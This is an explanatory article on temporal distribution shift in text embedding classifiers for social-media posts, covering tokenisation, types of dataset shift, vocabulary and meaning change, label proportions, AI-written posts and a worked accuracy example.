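# How text embedding models lose accuracy on social-media posts from later years

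## Text embeddings, classifiers and shift over time

A text embedding is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that a model computes from a text so that texts used in similar ways get nearby vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find relevant documents, and researchers use them to group or classify texts. To classify social-media posts, a developer has people label some posts (hateful or harmless, Republican or Democrat) and trains a small classifier to predict each label from the post's vector. The classifier then runs on unlabelled posts, sometimes for years.

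In the years after a classifier is trained, people change what they post about and how they write, but the classifier stays the same, so its accuracy often falls. The drop depends on the task and ranges from nothing to about 40 points on a 100-point scale. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) reported the largest drop, in *Time Waits for No One!*, for classifying American politicians' tweets by party.

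### From a post to a label

A classifier that picks out posts whose writers report getting a vaccine might receive this invented example: "covid booster done, arm is killing me". A program called a tokeniser first splits the post into units from a fixed list. The list for BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, has 30,000 units (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Common words are single units and rarer ones are split into pieces, so "covid", a word coined in 2020, may become "co" and "vid". *RoBERTa* (2019) describes a retrained and improved BERT that uses 50,000 units built up from bytes, which can encode any input. This includes emoji that did not exist when the developers fixed the list, though the encoder may not have learned anything useful about them.

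The encoder is a neural network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. It looks up a vector for each token and revises these vectors layer by layer (the smaller BERT has 12 layers), each time mixing in information from the other tokens. "Killing" therefore gets a different vector beside "arm" and "me" than in a crime report. The classifier takes one vector for the whole post. BERT's tokeniser puts a special marker in front of every text, and developers commonly use the marker's final vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller model. Many other encoders average the token vectors instead. Both methods are called pooling.

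Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words in total, and adjusting the network until it predicted the hidden tokens well from the words around them. This training needs no labels, but it ties the encoder to the way people wrote in those books and articles and to the date the collection ended.

The last part is the classifier head, a small layer trained on the labelled posts. For each possible label k it holds a list of weights wₖ, as long as the embedding e. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up gives a score for the label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

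P(label k) = exp(wₖ · e) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · e)

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. With two labels, a head on the smaller BERT has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the encoder. The head divides the vector space with a flat boundary, and a post's label depends on which side of the boundary its vector is on.

A developer can train only the head and leave the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", or can fine-tune the model, which adjusts the weights of both on the labelled posts. Devlin and colleagues described both approaches, calling the frozen one "feature-based", and warned that the marker's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Both remain in use, and *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) reports results for each. The choice matters for posts from later years because, with a frozen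 encoder, everything learned from the labelled posts is in the head, whereas in fine-tuning, training also changes the vectors to reflect those posts and the habits of the year they come from.

### Word vectors, BERT and current embedding models

Before BERT, most embeddings were static, meaning each word had the same vector in every sentence. The best-known sets are word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). GloVe derives its vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. A post's embedding could then be the average of its word vectors. "Booster" contributes the same numbers to a post about vaccines as to one about rockets, and a word outside the vocabulary contributes nothing of its own. The vocabulary also reflects when the vectors were trained. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that the 2014 GloVe vectors have no entry for "covid". The paper's 2024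 retraining on Wikipedia and newswire text added more than 700,000 words.

BERT and RoBERTa are contextual encoders, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) lists four generations of embeddings, in order: static vectors, contextual encoders, sentence encoders such as Sentence-BERT, and embeddings taken from large language models. Most direct measurements of accuracy on later social-media posts used older encoders, from 2018 to 2022.

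Current general-purpose embedding models usually start from a pretrained language model and add contrastive training, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe as the standard recipe. The training data are pairs of texts that belong together: a question and its answer, a title and its article, a social-media post and a comment on it. For a text a, its partner b and a set of unrelated texts cᵢ, the network minimises

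loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, b)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(a, cᵢ)/τ) ) ]

where s measures how similar two embeddings are and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong candidates count. The loss is small when a lies much closer to b than to any of the others. Training thus pulls partners together and pushes unrelated texts apart, and the resulting vectors can serve many tasks without fine-tuning.

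*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) announced a Google embedding model in October 2026, with weights that anyone can download. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) presents a family of embedding models built on the Qwen3.5 language models with 51 million training pairs. Both handle images as well as text. Xie also notes that the leading suppliers do not release their full post-training data, whether they sell access over the internet (Google, Amazon and ByteDance, for example) or publish weights (Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA). A developer who buys vectors over the internet will generally treat the encoder as frozen, and may be unable to find out which years its training pairs come from.

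Developers mostly compare these models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the de facto reference leaderboard. MTEB uses fixed datasets and metrics so that scores are comparable. However, the texts in a fixed dataset do not get newer, so a high rank is not direct evidence that a model will be accurate on next year's posts.

### Three dates

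Three periods affect a classifier's accuracy. The pretraining period is when the encoder's unlabelled text was written, the labelling period is when the labelled training posts were written, and the test period is when the test posts were written. All three can differ. In one experiment in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) combined GloVe vectors from 2014 with labelled tweets from 2016 and tested the result on tweets from 2019. The labels mark names of people, places and organisations, so the classifier labels single words rather than whole tweets, but the three periods apply in the same way. The temporal gap, the test year minus the training year, is three years, while the vectors are at least five years older than the test tweets.

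An encoder can also be newer than the test posts. RoBERTa's pretraining text includes news from September 2016 to February 2019. If a researcher fine-tunes RoBERTa on tweets from 2014 and tests it on tweets from 2017, the labels are three years older than the test tweets, but the encoder has trained on text from as late as 2019, so nobody could have deployed that system in 2017. Agarwal and Nenkova found that most pretraining collections overlapped in time with their test data, and for several collections they could establish only a publication date.

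Luu and colleagues describe two ways a classifier can become outdated. The encoder can become outdated as people's language changes, and the labelled posts can become outdated as the relation between text and label changes. Some developers use continued pretraining, which means training the pretrained encoder further on unlabelled text, here from a chosen period, before training on the labelled posts. This can update the encoder, but it leaves the labels as old as before. Luu and colleagues consider the two problems hard to separate and measure their combined effect.

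### What a held-out score estimates

The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside a random part of the labelled posts, train on the rest and score the predictions on the part set aside. Write x for a post, y for its correct label, f(x) for the prediction, and p(x, y) for the joint distribution, which gives the probability of meeting each combination of post and label. The quantity of interest is the expected error:

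R = Σ p(x, y) · L(y, f(x)), summed over all posts and labels,

where L is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Nobody can compute R, because nobody has all the posts. But if the held-out posts are independent draws from p, and played no part in training or in choosing the model, then their average error is an unbiased estimate of R. With 1,000 held-out posts and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

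The p in this formula is the distribution of the labelling period. Accuracy in a later year depends on that year's distribution, so the held-out score can estimate it only if the two distributions are the same. If they differ, the score is still a good estimate of accuracy on posts like the old ones. Labelling another 100,000 posts from the same months makes the score more precise but no closer to the later accuracy. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) argue in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that the assumption of matching distributions routinely fails for language models, since people mostly use them on text written after the training data. A chronological split at least matches how the classifier will be used, because every test post is later than every training post.

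Developers have to assume something about how data from different years are related. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with an extreme case in which the photographs stay the same, but everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa. The classifier is now wrong about every photograph it used to label correctly, but a developer who sees only the new photographs cannot tell that anything has changed.

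### Inputs, label proportions and the link between them

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, speak of dataset shift whenever the joint distribution in training differs from the one at test. Temporal distribution shift is the case in which the two distributions belong to different periods. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

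p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x) describes which posts people write, p(y) how common each label is, p(y|x) how likely a label is given the post, and p(x|y) what posts with a given label look like. These factors form two pairs, p(x) with p(y|x) and p(y) with p(x|y). Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in a pair and holds the other fixed.

- **Change in the inputs (covariate shift).** p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 are longer and mention more names.
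- **Change in the label proportions (label shift, or prior probability shift).** p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. In the politicians' tweets that Luu and colleagues collected, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.
- **Change in the link between text and label (concept shift).** p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. A platform widens its definition of hate speech, say, and a post that was acceptable last year is a violation this year, word for word.

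The first two examples each document a change in one factor, but they do not show that the other factor stayed fixed, and in real posts it seldom does. The kinds of shift also overlap mathematically, because a change in p(y) can change p(y|x) even when p(x|y) is fixed. Suppose a phrase is always 1.5 times as common in Republican tweets as in Democratic ones. When there are twice as many Republican tweets, the odds that a tweet with the phrase is Republican are 3 to 1. When there are twice as many Democratic tweets, the odds are 3 to 4, and Democrat becomes the better guess, even though neither party has changed how it writes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) accordingly lists p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) as all changing under label shift, with only p(x|y) fixed.

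Moreno-Torres and colleagues deal with the overlap by asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A politician's party comes before the tweet, so p(y)p(x|y) is the natural split, whereas a moderator's verdict depends on the post, which favours p(x)p(y|x). When the label comes first, they define concept shift as a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed, as when parties keep their share of the tweets but start to write differently. They mention simultaneous changes in both factors only for completeness, describing them as rarer than the other shifts and too hard to solve. It is hard to assume that such changes are rare on a social network, where one election can bring new topics, a new balance of parties and new uses for old slogans within weeks.

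### Accuracy, F1 and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of posts that get the right label. It flatters a classifier when one label dominates: if 80% of posts are harmless, a program that answers "harmless" every time is 80% accurate. Researchers therefore often report F1, which they compute for one class at a time. Precision is the share of the posts predicted to be in the class that really are in it, recall is the share of the posts really in the class that the classifier finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

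F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. The program that always answers "harmless" scores 0.89 on the harmless class and 0 on the other, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all classes before computing the score, so common classes weigh more. A "point" is one hundredth on any of these scales.

F1 complicates comparisons between years because it changes with the share of posts that are hateful, even if the classifier's error rates on hateful and harmless posts stay the same. For example, a classifier that finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.84 for the hateful class if half of all posts are hateful. If only a tenth are, F1 drops to 0.59 because the false alarms slightly outnumber the correctly flagged posts.

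Perplexity needs no labels. It measures how well a language model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. For encoders like BERT, researchers use the probabilities of hidden tokens instead. Anyone with a model can compute perplexity on this month's posts without paying annotators, so it is a convenient measure of how far the language has moved since pretraining. It does not measure whether a classifier's labels are right. Agarwal and Nenkova add that perplexity is sensitive to document length, so a new character limit could change it even if people kept writing about the same things.

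## What changes in social-media posts from year to year

People on a social network pick up new words, give old words new senses and discuss new topics. The platform and the mix of people who use it also change. Researchers have measured many of these changes, mostly on Twitter (now X), by comparing posts from different years.

### Vocabulary

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, measured how long words stay in use in three collections: tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, tweets on any subject from 2013 to 2020, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. Within each collection they took the same number of texts from every year and kept the label proportions constant. They then classified words by the years in which they occur:

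- **Emerging words** appear for the first time in a given year.
- **Dying words** were in use for at least two years and then never appear again.
- **Seasonal words** appear in at least two years, but not in all of them.
- **Unique words** appear in one year only.
- **Common words** appear in every year.

In both Twitter collections, about 60% of the vocabulary was unique to one year. In the book reviews, seasonal words outnumbered unique ones. This is partly because the reviews cover 19 years, which gives a word more chances to reappear. But a longer period also makes it harder for a word to appear every year, and the reviews still had more words that did so than either set of tweets. Emerging and dying words were most prominent in the tweets about gender equality, although tweets not limited to one subject might be expected to vary more. Alkhalifa and colleagues think this is because people's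 opinions on gender equality were changing.

The 60% is a share of distinct words, so a misspelling that one person typed once counts as much as "the". The share of unique words in a typical tweet is far smaller. The tweets' yearly vocabulary also grew over time, while the reviews' vocabulary shrank. Alkhalifa and colleagues suggest that social media attracts a wider range of writers. Longer tweets may also have contributed, because the researchers held the number of tweets constant, not the number of words.

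Luu and colleagues listed the 10,000 most frequent words in each period's training texts and calculated how much of the list any two periods shared. Periods closer together shared more words. The lists changed considerably for most kinds of text, but hardly at all for restaurant reviews on Yelp. On Twitter, even these frequent words changed within a few years.

Vocabulary overlap is also related to accuracy. Across pairs of training and test periods, Luu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between word overlap and F1 for classifying politicians' tweets by party. The correlation was 0.51 for sorting names in tweets into people, places and organisations, and 0.14 for Yelp ratings. Alkhalifa and colleagues used a "familiarity score", the number of words that the training and test years share divided by the number that occur only in the test year. If 6,000 of a test year's 10,000 distinct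 words also occur in the training year, the score is 6,000 / 4,000 = 1.5. Its correlation with macro-F1 was between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three collections. Both measures require only unlabelled posts. These correlations do not show that unfamiliar words cause the errors, because overlap and accuracy both tend to fall as the gap between the two periods grows.

The symbols people use to express feelings have changed as well. In *The emojification of sentiment on social media*, Yin, Alkhalifa and Zubiaga (2021) collected 184 million tweets from January 2013 to June 2020, in seven languages, that each contained an emoji or an emoticon such as ":)". In 2013 emoticons were still more common than emojis in Spanish, French and Italian, but by 2020 emojis were far more common in all seven languages. ":)" was the most popular positive symbol in 2013 and had dropped out of the top five by 2019, but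 ":(" was still the second most popular negative symbol in 2020.

### Names, events and hashtags

Some new names are new strings of letters, like "covid". Others are ordinary words that now also name a game, an album or a television character, and these are harder to notice because the word is already in every vocabulary.

Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, used a score that can pick out such words. They trained separate static word vectors on posts from two periods, P and Q, and listed the k nearest neighbours of each word w in both sets of vectors. The word's stability is the share of neighbours that the lists have in common:

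S(w) = |N_P(w) ∩ N_Q(w)| / k

A word's stability score ranges from 0, if it keeps none of its neighbours, to 1, if it keeps them all. Everyday words such as "eat", "city" and "pain" were among the most stable. Unstable words included names of video games ("warzone"), characters and celebrities ("sandy", "rose") and sports teams ("twins", "braves"). On Twitter they also included many hashtags, which people attach to very different conversations.

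Scores were generally lower on Twitter than on Reddit. Harrigian and Dredze had expected this because conversations on Twitter tend to follow current events, while Reddit communities form around interests that change more slowly.

An event can also change how often and why people use an existing word. In August 2019, "suicide" became much more frequent because people were discussing the death of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. A program that monitored mental health by counting the word would have falsely indicated a mental health crisis.

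### Word meaning

For the *TempoWiC* benchmark, Loureiro (2022) asked people to judge whether words had changed meaning on Twitter. The candidates were 82,000 English words from the lexical database WordNet, which excludes new coinages. Loureiro searched 100 million tweets from January 2019 to September 2021 for words that suddenly became popular and chose the top ten for each month, 210 in all. For each word, Loureiro gathered tweets from its most popular day and from the same date a year earlier, so that seasonal habits would not look like a change in meaning. Annotators then read pairs of tweets, one from each date, and decided whether the word meant the same in both.

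Loureiro first ran a trial with ten pairs per word and kept the words whose meaning differed in more than three pairs. He later dropped the words on which the annotators agreed too little. Three annotators judged each of the remaining pairs, and the majority decided. The final benchmark has 34 words and 3,297 pairs.

The meaning of "delta" differed in all 100 pairs of posts from August 2020 and August 2021, when people were discussing the Delta variant of the coronavirus. "Folklore" differed in 92% of pairs after Taylor Swift released an album with that title, and "villager" in 64% after a new Animal Crossing game came out. "Teargas" became popular in July 2020 but differed in only 3% of pairs. Loureiro selected words that were trending and likely to have changed meaning, so these percentages do not estimate how often words change meaning in general.

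Annotators do not always agree on what counts as a new meaning. The meaning of "mask" differed in 76% of pairs, and one published example contrasts a cosmetic face mask in 2019 with a pandemic mask in 2020. But agreement between annotators was only 0.26 for "mask", compared with 1 for "delta", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Loureiro also tested whether encoders could distinguish the old and new meanings. The most successful method computed the word's contextual vector in each of two tweets and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. It reached a macro-F1 of 70, compared with 50 for random guessing, using a version of RoBERTa further pretrained on tweets up to the end of 2019. A similar model trained on tweets up to the end of 2021, which would have included the new meanings, reached only 64, and Loureiro left explaining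 the difference to future work. The vectors from these encoders, which date from 2019 to 2022, reflected changes in meaning, but not reliably.

Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar reported in *Diachronic degradation of language models* (2018) that word meanings change measurably on social media within a few years. The first months of the pandemic brought many such changes at once. Harrigian and Dredze examined words that people with depression had used unusually often in earlier posts, and compared the words' most common contexts in 2019 and 2020. "Panic" shifted from fear to panic buying, "cuts" from physical injuries to economic cuts, and "isolated" from feeling detached to being in quarantine.

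To find out whether this matters in practice, Harrigian and Dredze trained classifiers to recognise users with depression from the words and phrases in their posts. They made several versions of each classifier, each leaving out a different number of the less stable words. On held-out posts from the same years as the training data, all versions that kept at least 40% of the vocabulary had nearly the same F1. They then used these versions to estimate how the share of Twitter and Reddit users with depression had changed between spring 2019 and spring 2020. Some versions estimated a rise and others a fall. For one Twitter dataset, the highest and lowest estimates differed by almost 10 percentage points.

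There is no record of the true change among these users, so the experiment cannot show which version is best. But a developer who relied on the historical test scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to another and would not have known that the result depended on the choice.

### Label proportions

The politicians' tweets went from a two-to-one Republican majority in 2015 to the reverse in 2020. A program that always answered "Republican" would therefore have been right about at least two thirds of the tweets in 2015 and at most about a third in 2020.

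Luu and colleagues measured such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share of each label k in a later period with its share in the first:

KL = Σₖ p_later(k) · log( p_later(k) / p_first(k) )

The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same and about 0.23, using natural logarithms, if they reverse from 2:1 to 1:2. Luu and colleagues found notable changes in three of their eight tasks. They warn that the way researchers collected or annotated the other datasets may conceal changes that would be visible in unfiltered data. Collection also affects the party ratio, because Luu and colleagues left out independents, politicians who changed parties and accounts that Twitter had suspended, including Donald Trump's.

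A labelling method can by itself produce a change in proportions. Yin and colleagues labelled 184 million tweets as positive or negative according to their emojis and emoticons. The share of negative tweets rose over the years in most languages, but they do not conclude that people became unhappier. As emoticons went out of fashion, the method captured fewer tweets, and it lost more positive ones because positive emoticons declined faster. Alkhalifa and colleagues avoided this problem in their general Twitter collection by taking equal numbers of positive and negative tweets from each year.

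### The platform and its users

Language usually changes gradually, but a platform can change the form of posts suddenly. In November 2017 Twitter raised its length limit from 140 to 280 characters. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022) reports that 9% of English tweets were exactly 140 characters long before the change, because people condensed their messages to fit. The limit therefore affected writing style and content as well as length.

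*Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (2020) tracked the change from a 140-character to a 280-character limit in a 1% sample of all tweets over about three years. Tweets of around 140 characters became rarer immediately, while tweets of around 280 characters became more common for about six months. Labelled tweets from early 2018 therefore come from a period when users were still adjusting. Very long tweets were much more common on Twitter's website than in its mobile apps, so a change in the devices people use would also change the length of posts.

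The people posting also change. Yin and colleagues collected 184 million tweets from about 55 million accounts, and 60% of these accounts contributed only one tweet. Comparing two years therefore largely means comparing different people. Yin and colleagues also noticed that Chinese tweets increased while tweets in most other languages declined, and they suspect that Twitter had changed how it drew its public sample. Web archives have a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues found that the mix of topics in three collections of web pages changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive the pages came from, widened its coverage.

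### Posts written with AI

Since late 2022, language models have written or edited a growing share of online text. Thomas and colleagues found that signs of AI writing in web collections were flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. Both results are about web pages, and social platforms differ too much for a single figure to describe them.

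*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) applied a detector of AI-generated text to 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share classified as AI-generated rose from 1.8% to 37.0% on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1% to 39.0% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The starting figures predate ChatGPT by ten months and are probably mostly false positives.

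More recent figures come from companies that sell AI detectors. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reported that the company Pangram's software had flagged one in four long posts seen by users of its browser extension. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* lists the shares of fully AI-generated posts by platform, from over a million posts scanned between April and June 2026:

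| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports similar results from GPTZero, another detector company, for 43 million posts scanned since mid-July 2026. GPTZero's software flagged over 18% of all posts and 42% of those on LinkedIn. Neither company's sample is random, because each contains only posts that the company's own users came across.

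Reddit may contain more machine-written text than studies have detected. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found little machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities and months. They counted only very confident detections in long texts, which excluded about three quarters of all comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found almost identical detector scores for posts and comments from 2021–22 and from 2024–25. But it also found that Fast-DetectGPT, the detector La Cava and colleagues used, does not reliably recognise machine-written comments.

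AI assistance also changes features that a classifier may rely on. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored almost a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had shaped the text. They compared posts by the same author. For each 0.1 increase in the score, a post was 3.0% longer, 11.9% less likely to contain a link, 1.2% less likely to contain a hashtag and 3.1% more likely to include a request for comments. These later posts would therefore differ in style from the training data of a classifier trained on LinkedIn posts from 2020, even if the same people were still writing about the same things.

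### Which kind of shift each change is

The table gives the closest of the three kinds of shift for each change, and a circumstance in which another kind would be involved.

| Change | Closest kind of shift | When another kind is involved |
|---|---|---|
| New words, names and hashtags | Inputs | Opponents take over a hashtag, so it no longer indicates the same opinion |
| New meanings of existing words | Link between text and label | The classifier can tell the meanings apart from the rest of the post |
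| More tweets from one party | Label proportions | The parties also start to write differently |
| Fewer emoticons in automatically labelled tweets | Label proportions | Emojis replace emoticons in the text as well |
| Longer tweets and new users | Inputs | The new users are more likely to belong to one class |
| AI-written posts | Inputs | Harmless and hateful users adopt AI at different rates |

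Measurements of the posts alone cannot always distinguish these kinds of change. Luu and colleagues describe vocabulary overlap as a simple way to measure a change in the inputs. But if Democrats began to tweet more and neither party changed how it wrote, words typical of Democrats would enter the list of the 10,000 most frequent words, and the overlap would still fall.

When a word's meaning changes, the kind of shift depends on what the classifier can distinguish. Suppose people with depression write 30% of the posts that use "panic" to mean fear and 5% of those about panic buying. If 80% of posts containing the word are about fear and the rest are about panic buying, people with depression write 25% of all posts with "panic". If instead 80% are about panic buying, they write 10%. The link between text and label has therefore changed for a classifier that sees only the word, but if the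 classifier can tell the two uses apart, the link is the same and only the mix of posts has changed.

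## How a change in the posts becomes a wrong prediction

A change in the posts can cause errors in the tokeniser, the encoder or the head, though a later step sometimes makes up for an earlier step's error.

### Splitting a new name into old pieces

A tokeniser rarely fails outright on a new word. In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021), Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues built a list of word pieces from 2013 tweets and applied it to 2014 tweets. Only 0.54% of the tokens were unknown, but the tokeniser split "griezmann", a French footballer's surname, into "gr", "ie", "zman" and "n", and "#unesco" into "#un", "es" and "co". These pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so the vectors that the encoder looks up for them contain little information about football or the United Nations.

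To measure the effect of an outdated list alone, the researchers trained an encoder on tweets from 2017 but gave it the 2013 list. The task was to predict which of 16 country hashtags belonged to a tweet. Micro-F1 was 6.57% lower than with a list from 2017. An encoder pretrained on tweets from 2016 was only one year out of date, but its score was about 25% lower (0.418 instead of 0.561).

New words cause different problems depending on whether the word itself is new or only its meaning. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *NEO-BENCH*, collected 2,505 words and phrases that became popular between about 2020 and 2023. Tokenisers broke up wholly new words the most. Existing words with a new sense stayed in one piece, but language models tended to interpret them literally. For example, one model defined "angel shot", a coded request for help from a bartender, as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. Translation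 systems of the time, including GPT-4, correctly translated 34–47% of 100 sentences that each contained a new word, and 67–73% when the researchers replaced the new word with a common one that also fitted. Newer models' training data will include these words, but not the words that people have coined since.

### Old associations in the encoder

In "griezmann scores again", the words around the unfamiliar name suggest sport. A post with just the name and three exclamation marks has no such words, so the encoder has only the name's subword pieces to use.

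BERT can also guess facts about people from how their names look. *E-BERT* (2019) points out that BERT can score well on questions about people's native languages without any facts about them, because people with Italian-sounding names frequently speak Italian. These guesses are wrong when a person's native language doesn't match their name. Older static vectors could cause cruder errors. Carlson and colleagues found that a system using GloVe vectors from 2014 sometimes failed to recognize "COVID-19" as a name, and confused non-Western people's names with places more often than a system using the 2024 vectors.

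Names also strongly affect more recent embeddings. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared a short story about a man called Alejandro with two others. One told the same story with different names, and the other kept "Alejandro" but had the opposite meaning. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the original's similarity was 0.755 to the renamed story and 0.826 to the one with the opposite meaning. Most of the embedding models in the comparison also rated the story with the opposite meaning as more similar. If a new member of Congress shares a surname with a well-known senator from the other party, tweets about the newcomer could get vectors close to those of old tweets about the senator.

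### Vectors in unfamiliar places

A misplaced vector matters only if it changes the label the head assigns. The vector may land where there were few training posts, but the head's flat boundary divides the whole space, so the head still assigns a label, often with high confidence. With two labels, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the vector's distance from the boundary. If the odds are 9 to 1 at some distance, they are 81 to 1 at twice that distance, whether or not any training post was nearby.

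There is evidence that a post's position helps to predict errors. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one year of Amazon reviews at a time to classify reviews as positive or negative, and tested it on reviews from later years. They then used each review's average distance from the training reviews to estimate the chance that the model had classified it correctly. When they compared a correctly classified review with a wrongly classified one, the correct one had the higher estimate about 83% of the time. With distances from RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the figure was only 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

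A new post's vector can also be close to those of many training posts whose labels no longer apply. Harrigian and Dredze give the example of "lonely", which is a weaker sign of depression around Valentine's Day, when more people use it about romance. A head trained on posts from the rest of the year would give the word too much weight then. Finally, the head's predictions depend partly on how common each label was in the training posts, and those proportions may be out of date.

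### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. For two labels, the head's weights define one direction in the vector space, w = w₁ − w₂. A post's position along that direction is

z = (w · e) / |w|

and the head predicts label 1 if z is above a threshold. (Most heads add a constant to each label's score, which sets the threshold.) Suppose the two labels are equally common. The positions of posts with label 2 follow a normal distribution with mean −1, those of posts with label 1 follow one with mean +1, and both have variance 1. The threshold is 0. Write Φ(a) for the share of a standard normal distribution below a. The classifier is right about a share Φ(1) = 0.841 of each class, so its accuracy is 84.1%.

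**Both classes move by 1 along the head's direction.** The means are now 0 and 2. Half the posts with label 2 are above the threshold and get the wrong label, while nearly all posts with label 1 get the right one:

½ Φ(0) + ½ Φ(2) = ½ × 0.500 + ½ × 0.977 = 73.9%

**Both classes move by 1 at right angles to that direction.** Every z stays the same, so accuracy is still 84.1%.

**The link between text and label reverses for 10% of posts.** The posts look the same as before, but a random tenth of them now have the opposite label. The classifier is right about these only where it used to be wrong:

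0.9 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.159 = 77.3%

**The label proportions reverse.** Suppose instead that label 2 was twice as common as label 1 in the training posts. The best threshold is then not 0 but ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, because a post halfway between the classes is more likely to have the common label. Accuracy is

⅔ Φ(1.35) + ⅓ Φ(0.65) = ⅔ × 0.911 + ⅓ × 0.743 = 85.5%

If label 1 becomes twice as common as label 2, the same threshold gives

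⅓ × 0.911 + ⅔ × 0.743 = 79.9%

The table also includes a case in which each class moves 0.5 towards the other, as might happen if two parties began to use each other's slogans. The second column shows how far the mean vector of all posts moves, assuming the classes differ only along the head's direction.

| Change | Movement of the mean | Accuracy before | After, old threshold | After, best new threshold |
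|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes move along the head's direction | 1 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| Both classes move at right angles to it | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| The link reverses for 10% of posts | 0 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Each class moves 0.5 towards the other | 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Label proportions reverse | 0.67 | 85.5% | 79.9% | 85.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 completely repairs the first case, and lowering it from 0.35 to −0.35 repairs the change in proportions. A new threshold cannot help when the link reverses for a random tenth of posts, because the more likely label at every position stays the same. If the affected posts have something in common, such as a hashtag that opponents have taken over, a head retrained on new labels might learn to treat them differently. A new threshold also cannot help when the classes move closer together, because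 they overlap more. The developer would then need vectors that separate the classes in some other way.

### Measured drift in embeddings

The second column of the table is the easiest to measure, because it requires no labels. Thomas and colleagues computed the mean embedding of each year's documents in three large collections of web pages and its distance from the mean for 2013:

Dₜ = | mean embedding in year t − mean embedding in 2013 |

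The collections ended between 2022 and 2025. The researchers used two sizes of Qwen3 embedding model, released in 2025, and MiniLM, a much smaller encoder from 2021. The distance rose almost steadily from year to year for every encoder and collection.

A distance between embeddings means little on its own, so the researchers compared how far a collection moved over time with the distances between collections, which different teams had filtered differently. Over the years, the mean of a single collection moved about as far as the distance between two of the collections in 2013, and half as far as the distance between another two. The documents shifted together more than they spread out or bunched up. With the Qwen3 encoders, the typical distance from a document to its tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than a tenth of the distance the mean moved. Common Crawl's wider coverage from 2017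 may account for some of the movement.

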